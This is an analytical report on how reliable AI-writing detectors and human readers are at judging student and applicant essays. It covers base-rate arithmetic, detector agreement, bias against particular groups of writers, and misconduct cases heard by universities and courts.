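Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000 and students wrote 9,000. Its detector catches 90% of the AI essays and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 900 AI essays and 90 honest ones. About one in 11 flagged essays is therefore honest. If the false positive rate is 5%, 450 of the 1,350 flagged essays are honest, or one in three.

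With b for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the general formula is

share of flags that are wrong = FPR × (1 − b) / [ FPR × (1 − b) + (1 − FNR) × b ]

The table applies it to a detector that catches 90% of AI essays.

| False positive rate | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 35% | 9% | 3% |
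| 5% | 73% | 33% | 11% |

A flag is most likely to be wrong where almost everyone is honest. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, only 16% of its flags are right.

A university can measure a detector's false positive rate on old essays, but the base rate, the share of essays that contain AI-generated text, is harder to find. Surveys such as Stephenson and Armstrong's count the students who have submitted such text. Some of them may have done it once and others every week, so the share of essays could be quite different.

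Fortunately, the university can limit the answer without knowing the base rate. The number of false flags can't exceed the false positive rate multiplied by the total number of essays, and the university knows how many essays the detector flagged. Therefore

share of flags that are wrong ≤ false positive rate / share of essays flagged

The admissions essays show how much the share of wrong flags can change. In 2022, GPTZero flagged 0.3% of the essays with high confidence, and almost all of those flags were wrong because ChatGPT had come out only the day before the deadline. In 2023 it flagged 9.0%. If its false positive rate was still 0.3%, at most about 3% of those flags were wrong. In 2025 it flagged 29.4%, and at the same false positive rate, at most about 1% of the flags were wrong. The detector was the same in all three years, but far more applicants were using AI in the later years.

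The share of texts a detector flags includes correct flags as well as false ones, though people sometimes mistake it for the false positive rate. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 14.9% of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The clean results on the older abstracts suggest a false positive rate of about 1% at most, so no more than about one in 15 of Pangram's flags on the recent abstracts would be wrong.

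These calculations all concern a large group of essays that nobody selected on suspicion. A single case is harder because it isn't obvious which group to compare it with. Visokay and colleagues mention that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review. A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it, and the author denied using AI. The relevant base rate could be the share of AI-generated stories among all the entries, among the finalists or among stories by writers with a similar record. Nobody knows any of these figures, so nobody can calculate a reliable probability of guilt from the flag.

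### Forty essays by one student

A false positive rate of 1% sounds small to a student with one essay to submit. Over a whole degree, the student might submit 40. If the errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

At a 1% false positive rate, an honest student who submits 40 essays would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag. Jisc's hypothetical students submit 24 pieces of work a year, or 72 over three years, which would raise the chance to 52%. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would lower the risk over 40 essays to 4%.

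Flags on a student's essays are probably not independent of each other, because the same person writes them all. Someone who prefers common words and regular sentences in October will probably still prefer them in March, so a student flagged once is more likely to be flagged again. Garland (2026) develops the point mathematically in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. The risk of a false flag depends on how far the student's own writing overlaps with AI output, and the person assessing an essay generally doesn't know how that student writes. The published rate is an average over many people and may not apply to any one of them.

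Imagine 100 honest students who each submit 40 essays. The detector never flags 90 of the students, but it flags 10% of the essays by the other 10. Its false positive rate is still 1%, or 40 false flags in total. If those flags fell at random, about 33 students would have at least one. Here only about 10 do, with an average of four each. A disciplinary panel could easily treat a student's fourth flag as strong confirmation of the first three, even though all four would have the same innocent cause.

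Each applicant submitted five admissions essays, which allows a rough check of whether false flags cluster on the same people. In 2020, Pangram wrongly labeled 1.4% of the essays "AI" or "mixed". Independent errors would have affected 6.8% of applicants, and the actual figure was 6.3%. In 2022, it wrongly labeled 2.8% of the essays. That would have affected 13.2% of applicants if errors were independent and 2.8% if they always fell on the same people. The actual figure was 11.9%, so false flags clustered much less than in the imagined class. This is reassuring about Pangram, though an overall figure could still conceal a handful of applicants with several false flags. It is weak evidence about predictability detectors, because they respond to habits that a writer carries from one essay to the next.

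Garland argues that better engineering can't remove this problem, since any useful detector that sees only the text must falsely accuse some people if human and AI writing overlap. That is correct, but the size of the problem depends on how much they overlap, and the audits suggest that the problem is small for most writers. A low average error rate doesn't protect a student who happens to write much as a language model does. Garland's conclusion that a score should never be the only evidence in a misconduct case matters a great deal for such a student.

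### When several detectors agree

A lecturer who doubts a flag might paste the essay into a few more detectors. If they all flag it, how much that strengthens the case against the student depends on whether the detectors make their mistakes on the same honest essays.

The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 clearly did. On average they flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, the chance that all seven would flag the same essay would have been the product of their seven rates. For a given average, that product is largest when the rates are equal, so it could not have exceeded

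0.613^7 ≈ 0.03

If the seven detectors had erred independently, all seven would have flagged about three of the 91 essays. They unanimously flagged 18, or 20%. All seven were apparently responding to the same plain vocabulary, so their agreement was closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, the first detector flagged 990, 90 of them honest. Suppose the lecturer runs those 990 through a second detector that also catches 90% of AI essays and has a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it will flag 810 of the AI essays and about one of the honest ones, so almost every writer with two flags will have used AI. If it still flags 810 AI essays but repeats half of the first detector's false positives, it will also flag 45 honest essays. About 5% of the writers with two flags will then be honest, compared with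 9% of those flagged by the first detector.

However, detectors do not always share their errors. Visokay and colleagues ran the open Pangram model, a trained classifier, and Binoculars, which measures predictability, on 1.77 million pages from before 2022 that contained English. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 5,422, so there was no sign that one detector's mistakes made the other's more likely. In the sample that both Pangram models scored, Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 pages that the open model had wrongly flagged, although the two models come from the same company.

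These were web pages, and page templates may explain many of the open model's mistakes better than writing style does. On student essays, a plain style could mislead two detectors at once. Still, the result shows that agreement between detectors can be strong evidence if they work differently and both have low false positive rates on similar texts. It also suggests that a clean result from a much better detector should count heavily against a flag from a weaker one.

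A lecturer using online detectors is unlikely to know whether two of them differ. Chambers and Kelley found one free website that was apparently running OpenAI's 2019 model, so two flags that seem independent could come from the same program. The lecturer might also keep trying detectors until one flags the essay. If five detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and err independently, the chance that at least one flags an honest essay is almost 5%.

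Two detectors can also both be wrong when they agree that an essay is human. Visokay and colleagues found that AI-generated texts that escaped one detector were more likely to escape the other, so two clean results are weaker evidence of innocence than they appear.

### Choosing a threshold by the harm of each error

A threshold can't be right or wrong until someone decides how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that an essay is AI-generated, taking both the text and the base rate into account. To flag it risks harm to an honest writer, with probability 1 − p. To let it pass risks a missed case, with probability p. A flag does less expected harm than a pass when

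p > harm of a false flag / (harm of a false flag + harm of a miss)

If a false flag and a miss are equally bad, the university should flag any essay that is more likely than not to be AI-generated. If a false flag is 19 times as bad as a miss, the university should flag an essay only when the probability that it is AI-generated exceeds 95%. That probability depends on the base rate, which is the share of all submitted essays that are AI-generated, so two universities that use the same detector and weigh the errors the same way may still need different score thresholds.

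The next table illustrates the choice by applying Jabarian and Imas's figures for Originality.ai on GPT-4.1's text to 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-generated. It uses the false positive rate the detector actually reached under each cap. The last three columns count the less serious error as one unit of harm and the more serious one as ten.

| Policy cap | False flags | Missed AI essays | Total harm if a false flag is ten times worse | Total harm if both are equally bad | Total harm if a miss is ten times worse |
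|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 287 | 337 | 292 | 2,875 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 72 | 572 | 122 | 770 |
| 1% | 94 | 36 | 976 | 130 | 454 |
| 5% | 428 | 0 | 4,280 | 428 | 428 |

A university that considers a false accusation ten times worse than a missed case should choose the strictest cap, even though it lets more than a quarter of the AI essays through. If the two errors are equally bad, 0.5% is best. A website that mainly wants to keep out fake reviews might reasonably choose 5%. (The audit contained no student essays, so the counts themselves are only illustrative.)

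Jabarian and Imas advise schools and universities to set a strict cap, partly because they expect it to spare students who used AI only to tidy up their language. The evidence for that benefit is weak. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested several thresholds on recent abstracts that an AI system had rewritten. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share flagged only from 85% to 80% for Pangram and from 49% to 48% for GPTZero. A much higher threshold might spare more of these writers, but an institution has little room to adjust a detector that scores most texts near 0 or 1.

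The institution has more control over the harm that a flag causes. Showing a tutor an early draft takes a student a few minutes, but a formal charge may take months to resolve. A university could therefore accept a looser cap for flags that lead only to a private conversation, as long as the conversation doesn't turn into an accusation.

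## Why human readers mistake good writing for AI writing

A tutor who talks to a student about a detector's flag also judges the work personally, and some accusations begin with a tutor's judgment alone. The tutor has information that the software lacks, such as the student's earlier essays and remarks in class. This information can expose cheating that a detector misses, but it can also mislead the tutor.

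### From surprise to suspicion

A tutor who expects a middling essay from a student and receives an excellent one will wonder why, and since late 2022 AI has been an obvious answer. A private teacher, a fourth draft or a topic the student loves would also explain the quality, but the tutor has usually seen none of these.

A surprisingly good essay is weaker evidence against a student when honest students often write one too. Suppose 10 students in a class of 100 have AI write their essays. Six of them hand in work far above their usual standard, and so do nine of the other 90, so only six of the 15 surprising essays, or 40%, are AI-generated. If the university hires writing tutors and 27 honest students improve that much instead of nine, the share falls to six in 33, or 18%, although each essay looks as surprising as before.

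References to books that don't exist are much stronger evidence, because honest students very rarely invent a source. They still don't establish who wrote the prose, since the student might have asked a chatbot for a reading list and copied it without checking. A sudden change between two pieces is also stronger evidence when the tutor can rule out innocent explanations, for instance because the student wrote the pieces a day apart.

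A tutor who judges an essay against what they expected from the student will suspect more honest work if that expectation was too low. Suppose a student's marks average 65 with a standard deviation of 5, and the tutor becomes suspicious of anything more than 10 marks above expectation. A tutor who expects 65 will suspect about 2% of this student's honest essays. A tutor who expects 55, perhaps because of the student's accent or school, will suspect half of them. A tutor with low expectations of a whole group would therefore falsely suspect many essays from that group, even if they applied the same rule to everyone.

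Readers who have never met a writer make similar comparisons. In May 2026 Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer, won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and within days people alleged online that AI had written his story. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that a journalist had received a misspelled, ungrammatical message from Nazir and wondered what it revealed about the polished story. It probably reveals very little, since people write messages quickly and revise stories. Nazir also said he dictated because of chronic health conditions. His accusers had also used Pangram, and a flag from a detector with so few false positives deserves far more weight than the spelling in a message. Nazir insists that the story is his own work, and the question was still unresolved in early June.

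### How well people can tell

Some people are very good at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested five freelancers who regularly used language models for writing and editing. The five read 300 nonfiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model had generated the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers' majority vote was wrong about one article, which was AI-generated. It correctly identified all 150 human articles, while the AI detector Pangram wrongly flagged three of them.

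Four other people, who didn't use language models for writing, judged the first batch of 60 articles and did about as well as chance. They recognized 57% of the AI articles but also called about 52% of the human articles AI. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5.

The public did poorly in a Japanese survey too. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, showed 403 people seven AI-generated comments on government policy and one written by a person. According to their table, 182 people (45.2%) recognized the human comment, 48% called it AI, and the rest were undecided. The paper's text puts the share who recognized it at only 31.5%, apparently by mistake, since the table gives that figure for people who took a comment generated by Claude for human writing.

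Raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* could also answer that a text was a mixture of human and AI writing. They recognized five of 30 human-written texts as human.

| Readers | Human-written texts they judged | Share they called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five frequent users, majority vote (Russell and colleagues) | 150 articles | 0% |
| The same five, individually | 150 articles | 1.3% to 12% |
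| Four people who didn't use AI for writing | 30 articles | about 52% |
| 403 members of the public (Zaitsu and colleagues) | 1 comment | 48% |
| Raters with a "mixture" option (*Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*) | 30 texts | 43%, plus 40% "mixture" |

Experience with AI text is probably the main reason for these differences. The frequent users and the other four readers judged the same 60 articles, so neither the language nor the AI model can explain the gap between them. However, the groups were tiny, and the researchers looked for other frequent users only after the first one had done almost perfectly.

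The Japanese task was also harder in some ways, because Zaitsu and colleagues spared their participants effort by choosing the shortest comments available. Only one comment was human-written, so an unusual choice of text could have changed the result a lot, and 48% is not a general false positive rate for Japanese readers. The comments did contain usable evidence, since a program that counted grammatical words, pairs of word types and phrase patterns correctly classified 99.8% of the 450 texts from which the researchers drew the eight.

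Pooling votes helps only if the individual readers have some skill. The five frequent users mistook 5.6% of human articles for AI writing on average. If five such readers erred independently, at least three of them would be wrong about the same human article only about 0.2% of the time. If five independent readers each erred 52% of the time, the majority would be wrong 54% of the time, slightly more often than one reader alone. The survey fits this pattern, since the most common verdict was right for only three of the eight comments.

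A university is more likely to rely on one confident lecturer than a panel of five, and even the frequent users sometimes made many false accusations individually. One, who had never used Claude, called 30% of the human articles AI in the batch that included Claude's output. Another made almost no false accusations until the last batch, in which a model had followed instructions to disguise its style, and then called 23% of the human articles AI. Watching for disguised AI text may have made that reader suspicious of ordinary journalism.

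Readers get better at telling AI text from human text when they practise with feedback. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers on 17 pairs of short passages, each with one human and one AI text. Participants who were told the right answer after every pair got 65.1% right overall, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. Those without feedback were least accurate at the highest level of confidence, where they were wrong more often than right.

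Lecturers are closer to the group without feedback, because they rarely find out for certain who wrote an essay. The feedback they do get can mislead them, since a lecturer may remember an accusation as a success when an innocent student couldn't disprove it. Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which new and experienced teachers judged essays by learners of English. Both groups were overconfident. The experienced teachers did slightly better on good essays but couldn't classify the weak ones.

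A chatbot's opinion on whether a text is AI-written is questionable. When Russell and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for a verdict, it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the human articles and missed over a quarter of the AI ones. Newer models may do better, but that isn't a safe assumption. *Granta*, the magazine that published Nazir's story, ran it through Claude and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human."

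### Words, dashes and tidy structure

Untrained readers often rely on the wrong signs. In the first batch of articles, the four inexperienced readers took almost any "fancy" word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI. The detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 flagged plain vocabulary and let richer vocabulary through, so a non-native writer who used rarer words to get past them could have made a human reader suspicious.

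The Czech participants without feedback expected AI text to be formal, cohesive and heavy with nouns. Their odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when they found the human passage easier to read as when they found the AI passage easier. They apparently associated readable prose with people and stiff prose with machines, so they did not treat all good writing as suspicious. This puts people whose profession or schooling rewards formality at a disadvantage.

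The frequent users knew more specific signs, such as the words "testament" and "crucial", lists of exactly three items, and quotations in which every expert sounds the same. They also counted flawless grammar as a mark of AI. But polish alone didn't mislead the five as a group, who correctly judged every human article to be human even though professionals had written and proofread them. When individual members mistook a human article for AI writing, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the article contained a word like "delve" or "crucial".

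Such signs can also go out of date or even reverse. The guide that Russell and colleagues compiled from the five readers' explanations in early 2025 listed dashes as a sign of human writing, because AI text tended to avoid them. By May 2026, people were citing Nazir's dashes as evidence of AI. Global Voices counted about 28 in a story of 3,385 words. Kirichenko notes that lists of telltale words go out of date because writers adapt once the lists are public. Nobody appears to have published a good measurement of how well "delve" or a dash separates human from AI text in late 2026, so a confident accusation based on either has little evidence to support it.

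Even an accurate list of phrases typical of AI would not work equally well for all writers. If a phrase appears in 20% of AI-generated essays and 2% of human ones, and 10% of all essays are AI-generated, then an essay with the phrase has about a 53% chance of being AI-generated. But if a school teaches the phrase, so that 20% of its pupils' own essays contain it too, the phrase is no evidence of AI use in that school's essays, and the chance stays at 10%.

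Something like this may be happening to writers educated in Kenya. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, marcusolang, a professional writer, describes spending days on a proposal, only for the recipient to ask for "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. The writer traces the style to the composition paper in Kenya's primary school leaving exam. Teachers drilled pupils in opening with a proverb, linking paragraphs with words like "furthermore", and replacing "walked" with grander phrases such as "strode purposefully". They also taught balanced sentences and a conclusion that returned to the opening.

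The post is good evidence of what one Kenyan learned at school, but it can't establish how often Kenyan writers face false suspicion. Its claim that this schooling produces the low perplexity detectors look for is less convincing, since grand vocabulary tends to raise perplexity. The risk from human readers seems more serious, even in Kenya. The opinion desk of People Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, believes that it receives at least two AI-written articles a day and can identify them without software. One of its signs is prose that is "too unnaturally consistent in style, grammar and tone", which is close to what the writer's teachers asked for.

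Other people also write tidily for ordinary reasons. Chambers and Kelley mention an autistic student who blamed a false accusation on her own "formulaic" writing. Global Voices repeats a second-hand account of a Trinidadian schoolgirl whose school treated "perfect" papers as AI-generated. She began adding mistakes on purpose and lost marks for them.

### What American teenagers reported

One national survey suggests that false suspicion is common in American schools and falls unevenly. For Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, Madden, Calvin and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn of the AI Era*, surveyed 1,045 teenagers aged 13 to 18 and their parents in spring 2024. Ten percent of the teenagers said that at least one teacher had flagged their work as AI-generated when it was not. The figure was 20% for Black teenagers, 10% for Latino teenagers and 7% for white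 ones. (The report gives the 10% as a share of all teenagers, but its chart by race covers only 771 respondents.)

Klein (2024), in *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI*, presented the racial gap as a fact about accusations, but the data are students' own reports of what happened to them. The answers were confidential, which gave students less reason to lie, but nobody checked whether their work was free of AI. A student who had used a chatbot for an outline might sincerely consider an accusation false while the teacher considered it correct.

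The survey's 10% is the share of students who say a teacher has ever mistaken their work for AI writing, not a false positive rate. Even a low error rate can affect many students over many assignments, so the survey is better evidence of how many students feel wronged than of how often teachers err.

The difference between Black and white teenagers was statistically significant, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Teachers may expect less of Black students and be more surprised by good work, as the tutor who expected 55 was, but the survey didn't measure expectations. Differences in AI use are another possible explanation. Among teenagers who used AI, Black teenagers were more likely than white teenagers to use it for homework help (59% against 47%) and to say that a teacher had asked them to use it for help with writing, editing or organizing their thoughts (27% against 11%). Greater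 use could lead to more accusations, both right and wrong, and to more disputes about what the teacher had allowed.

Detection software may also contribute to these mistakes. About 70% of the students who reported a false flag said that their work had also gone through a detector, and 27% said that it had not. The survey doesn't establish whether teachers became suspicious because of the detector or used it to confirm a suspicion they already had. Some detectors treat dialects differently. Desklib, for example, flagged more texts in African American English than in standard English.

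The figures are also more than two years old. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork, up from 40% in the 2024 report, but the announcement has no new figure for false accusations.

### When suspicion lowers the rating

A reader can penalize a writer without accusing anyone, and the writer may never find out. The best evidence of this is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, in which Isley, Gaebler and Goel analyzed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. The program prohibited AI, but its admissions office didn't use a detector.

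In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each essay that GPTZero classified as AI-generated was associated with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower. Adjusting for about 400 applicant characteristics, including grades, test scores and recommendation letters, reduced this penalty to 1.5 points per essay. Adjusting for essay quality as well raised it to 2.6 points, because the AI-generated essays were better on average, which had hidden part of the penalty. The typical applicant who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays, so the total penalty was roughly 3.5 to 6 points.

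To test whether officers could recognize AI text, the researchers asked five of them to read up to 100 past essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-generated. The officers used six-point scales to rate each essay's quality and the likelihood that AI had written it. Their AUROC was 0.70, which is better than chance but much worse than commercial detectors.

Quality ratings fell by about 0.11 points for each step up the suspicion scale, or about half a point from "very likely human" to "very likely AI", after the researchers adjusted for the applicant's background, an automated measure of essay quality and GPTZero's verdict. Once they took suspicion into account, GPTZero's verdict had no significant effect on the ratings. The officers seem to have penalized essays they believed were AI-written, whether or not they were right.

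About a third of the "likely AI" ratings went to essays that GPTZero had not classified as AI-generated. Some human-written essays therefore probably lost marks, although the researchers give no separate estimate for them. The share of mistaken ratings could be higher in real admissions, where AI-generated essays were less common than in the experiment. GPTZero flagged 9% of the essays from 2023. If the officers had been as accurate and as ready to suspect AI as in the experiment, more than four in five of the essays they suspected that year would have been human-written. For 2025, when GPTZero flagged 29%, the share would be just over half.

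The estimated admissions penalty for using AI can't show whether officers also marked down honest applicants by mistake. It compares applicants who used AI with those who didn't, so any such mistakes would lower the second group's results and make the penalty look smaller than it is.

It is less clear that the officers were punishing good writing. The essays they considered "very likely AI" also scored lower on the automated measure, though not as low as the officers rated them. An officer might suspect AI because an essay is bland, then mark it down for the same reason. The statistical adjustment should remove some of that effect, but the automated measure only approximated the officers' judgment, with a correlation of 0.70.

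Research on readers' attitudes doesn't settle whether believing that AI wrote a text is enough to lower a reader's rating of it. *How Creative is AI Writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2025) describes a large literature on algorithm aversion, a bias against algorithms compared with people. In one experiment it cites, by Köbis and Mossink, readers mildly disliked AI-generated poems whether or not they knew where the poems came from, so the label can't have been the only cause. A direct test would give two groups of admissions officers the same human-written essays and tell only one group that AI wrote them.

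## Misconduct findings in universities and courts

A tutor's suspicion or a detector's flag has no official effect until someone reports the student. The case may then go to an integrity officer or a panel, to an internal appeal and eventually to a court. Each side has to prove different things at different stages.

### Who has to prove what

| Stage | Who decides | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
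| Flag | The detector, at a threshold someone has chosen | Nobody has to show anything yet |
| Report | The instructor | The instructor gives reasons for suspecting a breach |
| Finding | An integrity officer or a panel | The university must show that misconduct is more likely than not |
| Sanction | Usually the same officer or panel | The university must justify the penalty |
| Internal appeal | Ideally someone new to the case | The student must usually point to an error, new evidence or an excessive penalty |
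| Ombudsman or court | An outsider | The student must usually show that the university acted unreasonably or broke its own rules |

Procedures differ between institutions, but in England and Wales the Office of the Independent Adjudicator says the burden of proof is on the university. The university should tell the student in writing what the suspected breach is and share all the evidence, including any detector report. If it finds misconduct, it should explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough.

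The usual standard of proof requires misconduct to be more likely than not. It is called the balance of probability or, at American universities, the preponderance of the evidence. This is a low standard for a serious penalty, because it treats a wrongful finding and a missed case as equally bad. Adelphi University's rules set this standard for a case that ended in a compulsory workshop, and the University of Minnesota used the same standard to expel a doctoral student.

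When a misconduct case reaches court, judges generally ask whether the university had a rational basis for its decision and followed its own procedures. Who wrote the essay is often no longer the main issue, so a student can win without proving authorship. A loss doesn't necessarily mean that the court itself concluded the student cheated.

### From a Turnitin score to a finding

Orion Newby, the Adelphi student who sued over a Turnitin score of 100%, is autistic. He enrolled in August 2024 with support from Bridges, the university's program for students with autism and related conditions. The judge, Marber (2026), describes the sequence of events in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, and Newsday reported the professor's reasons from court papers.

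On November 7, Newby submitted an essay for a history course after working on it with a Bridges tutor. Ten days later his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero. The two met on November 20, and Oelze filed a misconduct report the same day. His syllabus prohibited AI even for brainstorming, and he had already told Newby that an earlier piece sounded AI-generated.

Oelze wrote that he had never seen a higher Turnitin score but did not treat it as conclusive proof. He also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, and phrases such as "apostolic journeys" did not sound to him like a first-year's vocabulary. The essay strayed from the focus of the course, lacked details he had asked for and referred to works he had not assigned.

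Some of these reasons are stronger than others. "Too advanced" is a judgment about what Newby could be expected to write, and tutoring could explain the quality. His mother described going through essays with him sentence by sentence to improve them. The unassigned works and missing details are better evidence, since a chatbot that had never seen the syllabus might easily write an essay with both. But a student might also write such an essay by relying on a tutor who had never attended the class.

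Oelze said that when they met, Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant with AI features. Newby said he had mentioned help with grammar from his tutors, not Grammarly. His parents ran the essay through Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

On December 3, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, notified Newby that he had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop or the university would block his registration. A second offense could lead to suspension or expulsion. The notice stated that Oelze had found Newby responsible, but Oelze emailed Newby the next day to say he had thought LaCombe's team would make its own decision. It is hard to tell from this exchange who, if anyone, had weighed both sides of the case by then.

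Newby asked for an appeal and objected that he had received neither a fair hearing nor an adviser. LaCombe refused two days later, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that Oelze's evidence met their standards.

### What the New York court decided

Newby sued in July 2025 under Article 78 of New York's civil procedure rules, which lets a court review whether an institution acted arbitrarily or against its own rules (LCW, *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, 2026). Private universities have broad discretion over discipline, so Newby had to show that Adelphi's decision lacked a rational basis or that the university had not substantially followed its procedures. On January 28, 2026, Marber found both.

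Marber held that the finding was irrational because it depended on Oelze's report, which Oelze's own email undermined. This is a fairly generous reading of the email. Oelze advised Newby to remind the office that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay, but Oelze did not withdraw his own accusation.

The procedural faults are easier to see:

1. Adelphi's code of conduct gives students the right to an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one. The university argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied. Marber disagreed, because nothing in the code of conduct excluded such cases.
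2. LaCombe did not consider the results from the two other detectors, although the code promises a meaningful opportunity to be heard.
3. LaCombe issued the original decision and also had charge of the appeal, which made the right to appeal practically worthless.

Marber annulled the finding, canceled the sanction and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, but did not order the tuition refund Newby had asked for.

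Marber did not rule on who wrote the essay or on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, although the two sides had argued about its accuracy. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* nevertheless reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI. The difference matters for other students who hope to rely on the case. Adelphi had to consider the two contrary results, but it could have given them little weight, since a poor detector can easily miss AI text. If the university had allowed Newby an adviser, answered his evidence and sent the appeal to someone else, the court might have upheld a misconduct finding based on the same score.

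The decision also does not bind judges elsewhere, because the Supreme Court of Nassau County is a trial court despite its name. After the ruling, Adelphi told Newsday that it was evaluating the decision. Newby's mother said the family had spent six figures on legal costs.

### An expulsion that survived in Minnesota

In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour exam. He could use course materials but not AI. The university later expelled him, apparently its first expulsion over AI, according to Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*.

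The four faculty members who graded the exam thought Yang's answers didn't resemble his earlier writing and contained ideas from outside the course. They compared the answers with ChatGPT's. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) describes near-identical examples and several places where the wording matched exactly.

Yang submitted a 35-page defense and then had a formal hearing before five faculty members and students, where an advocate represented him and both sides questioned witnesses. The panel unanimously found against him. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence, although the university had submitted an AI-probability score over Yang's objection. The panel trusted the graders' ability to recognize AI text and cited irrelevant sources,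 missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony.

A federal court dismissed Yang's lawsuit in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on February 2, 2026. The appeals court held that substantial evidence supported the finding and that the university had followed its procedures. Some of Yang's other cases were still open that month.

Yang had an advocate, a full hearing and an appeal to a vice provost who had not sat on the panel. These procedural differences between the two cases explain at least as well as the evidence does why Minnesota won and Adelphi lost. Parts of the case against Yang were no stronger than the case against Newby. Yang already had a doctorate in economics, so he could be expected to know things the course hadn't covered. Lecturers' confidence that they can spot AI text is also a poor guide to their accuracy.

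The ChatGPT comparison is more persuasive, but its value depends on how closely an honest answer would have matched. Two economists who answer the same question may well choose the same textbook example. Investigators could check this by comparing the other candidates' answers with the same ChatGPT output. If those match almost as well, the resemblance probably comes from the subject. Long stretches of identical wording in only one candidate's answers would be much harder to explain that way.

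Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence". That was reasonable, since nobody could have prepared a reply to the new answers. It would be fairer to give both sides the prompts and outputs beforehand and let each run its own comparison. Yang complained that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The state court replied that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months.

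The expulsion also ended Yang's status as an international student and with it his right to stay in the United States.

### A Dubai thesis with invented rulings

A master's student in international dispute resolution law in Dubai lost his final appeal on October 29, 2026, almost three years after his university first accused him of misconduct. According to *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct* (Ali, 2026), an investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded that the student used AI for parts of his thesis and copied other material without proper acknowledgment. The university dismissed him from the program.

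The student argued that detection software could not provide conclusive evidence. An expert appointed by the appeal court had examined the thesis and found false legal references, including court rulings that did not exist. The Court of Cassation held that doubts about detectors did not invalidate this other evidence. It also rejected his objection that the expert should not have examined the references.

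Anyone can check a citation to a court ruling by looking it up, which they can't do with an AI detector's score. A law student who cites an invented judgment has failed to check a source, regardless of who wrote the work or invented the judgment, so the court did not have to decide how much of the prose came from AI.

### What is left without the score

The evidence in the three cases varies in how easily an honest student could answer it.

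| Evidence | Case | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Detector score | Newby | Honest writing that resembles AI output |
| Work that seems too advanced or goes beyond the course | Newby, Yang | Tutoring, earlier study or wide reading |
| Close matches with a chatbot's answers | Yang | Standard examples and wording in the field |
| Inconsistent explanations | Yang | Stress, poor memory or a misunderstanding |
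| Sources that don't exist | Dubai | Careless notes about a real source |

A panel can test a case by asking whether it would still find misconduct if nobody had run a detector. The panel in Yang's case said it would, because it did not rely on detection evidence. The Dubai court found the invented rulings sufficient. Without the Turnitin score, the case against Newby consisted of Oelze's impression of the writing, an essay that partly missed the assignment, and a disputed remark about Grammarly.

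The test also helps prevent double counting. If a detector flags an essay for its wording and a professor then decides the wording "does not carry the voice" of the student, the panel may think it has two pieces of evidence. But both may be reactions to the same sentences, and the professor may have read those sentences differently after seeing the detector's score of "100%".

### When students complain to an ombudsman

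The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) is a set of anonymous case summaries from England and Wales. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* counted six of them. Like the New York court, the ombudsman mostly examined how universities had reached their decisions and left the universities to judge who had written the essays.

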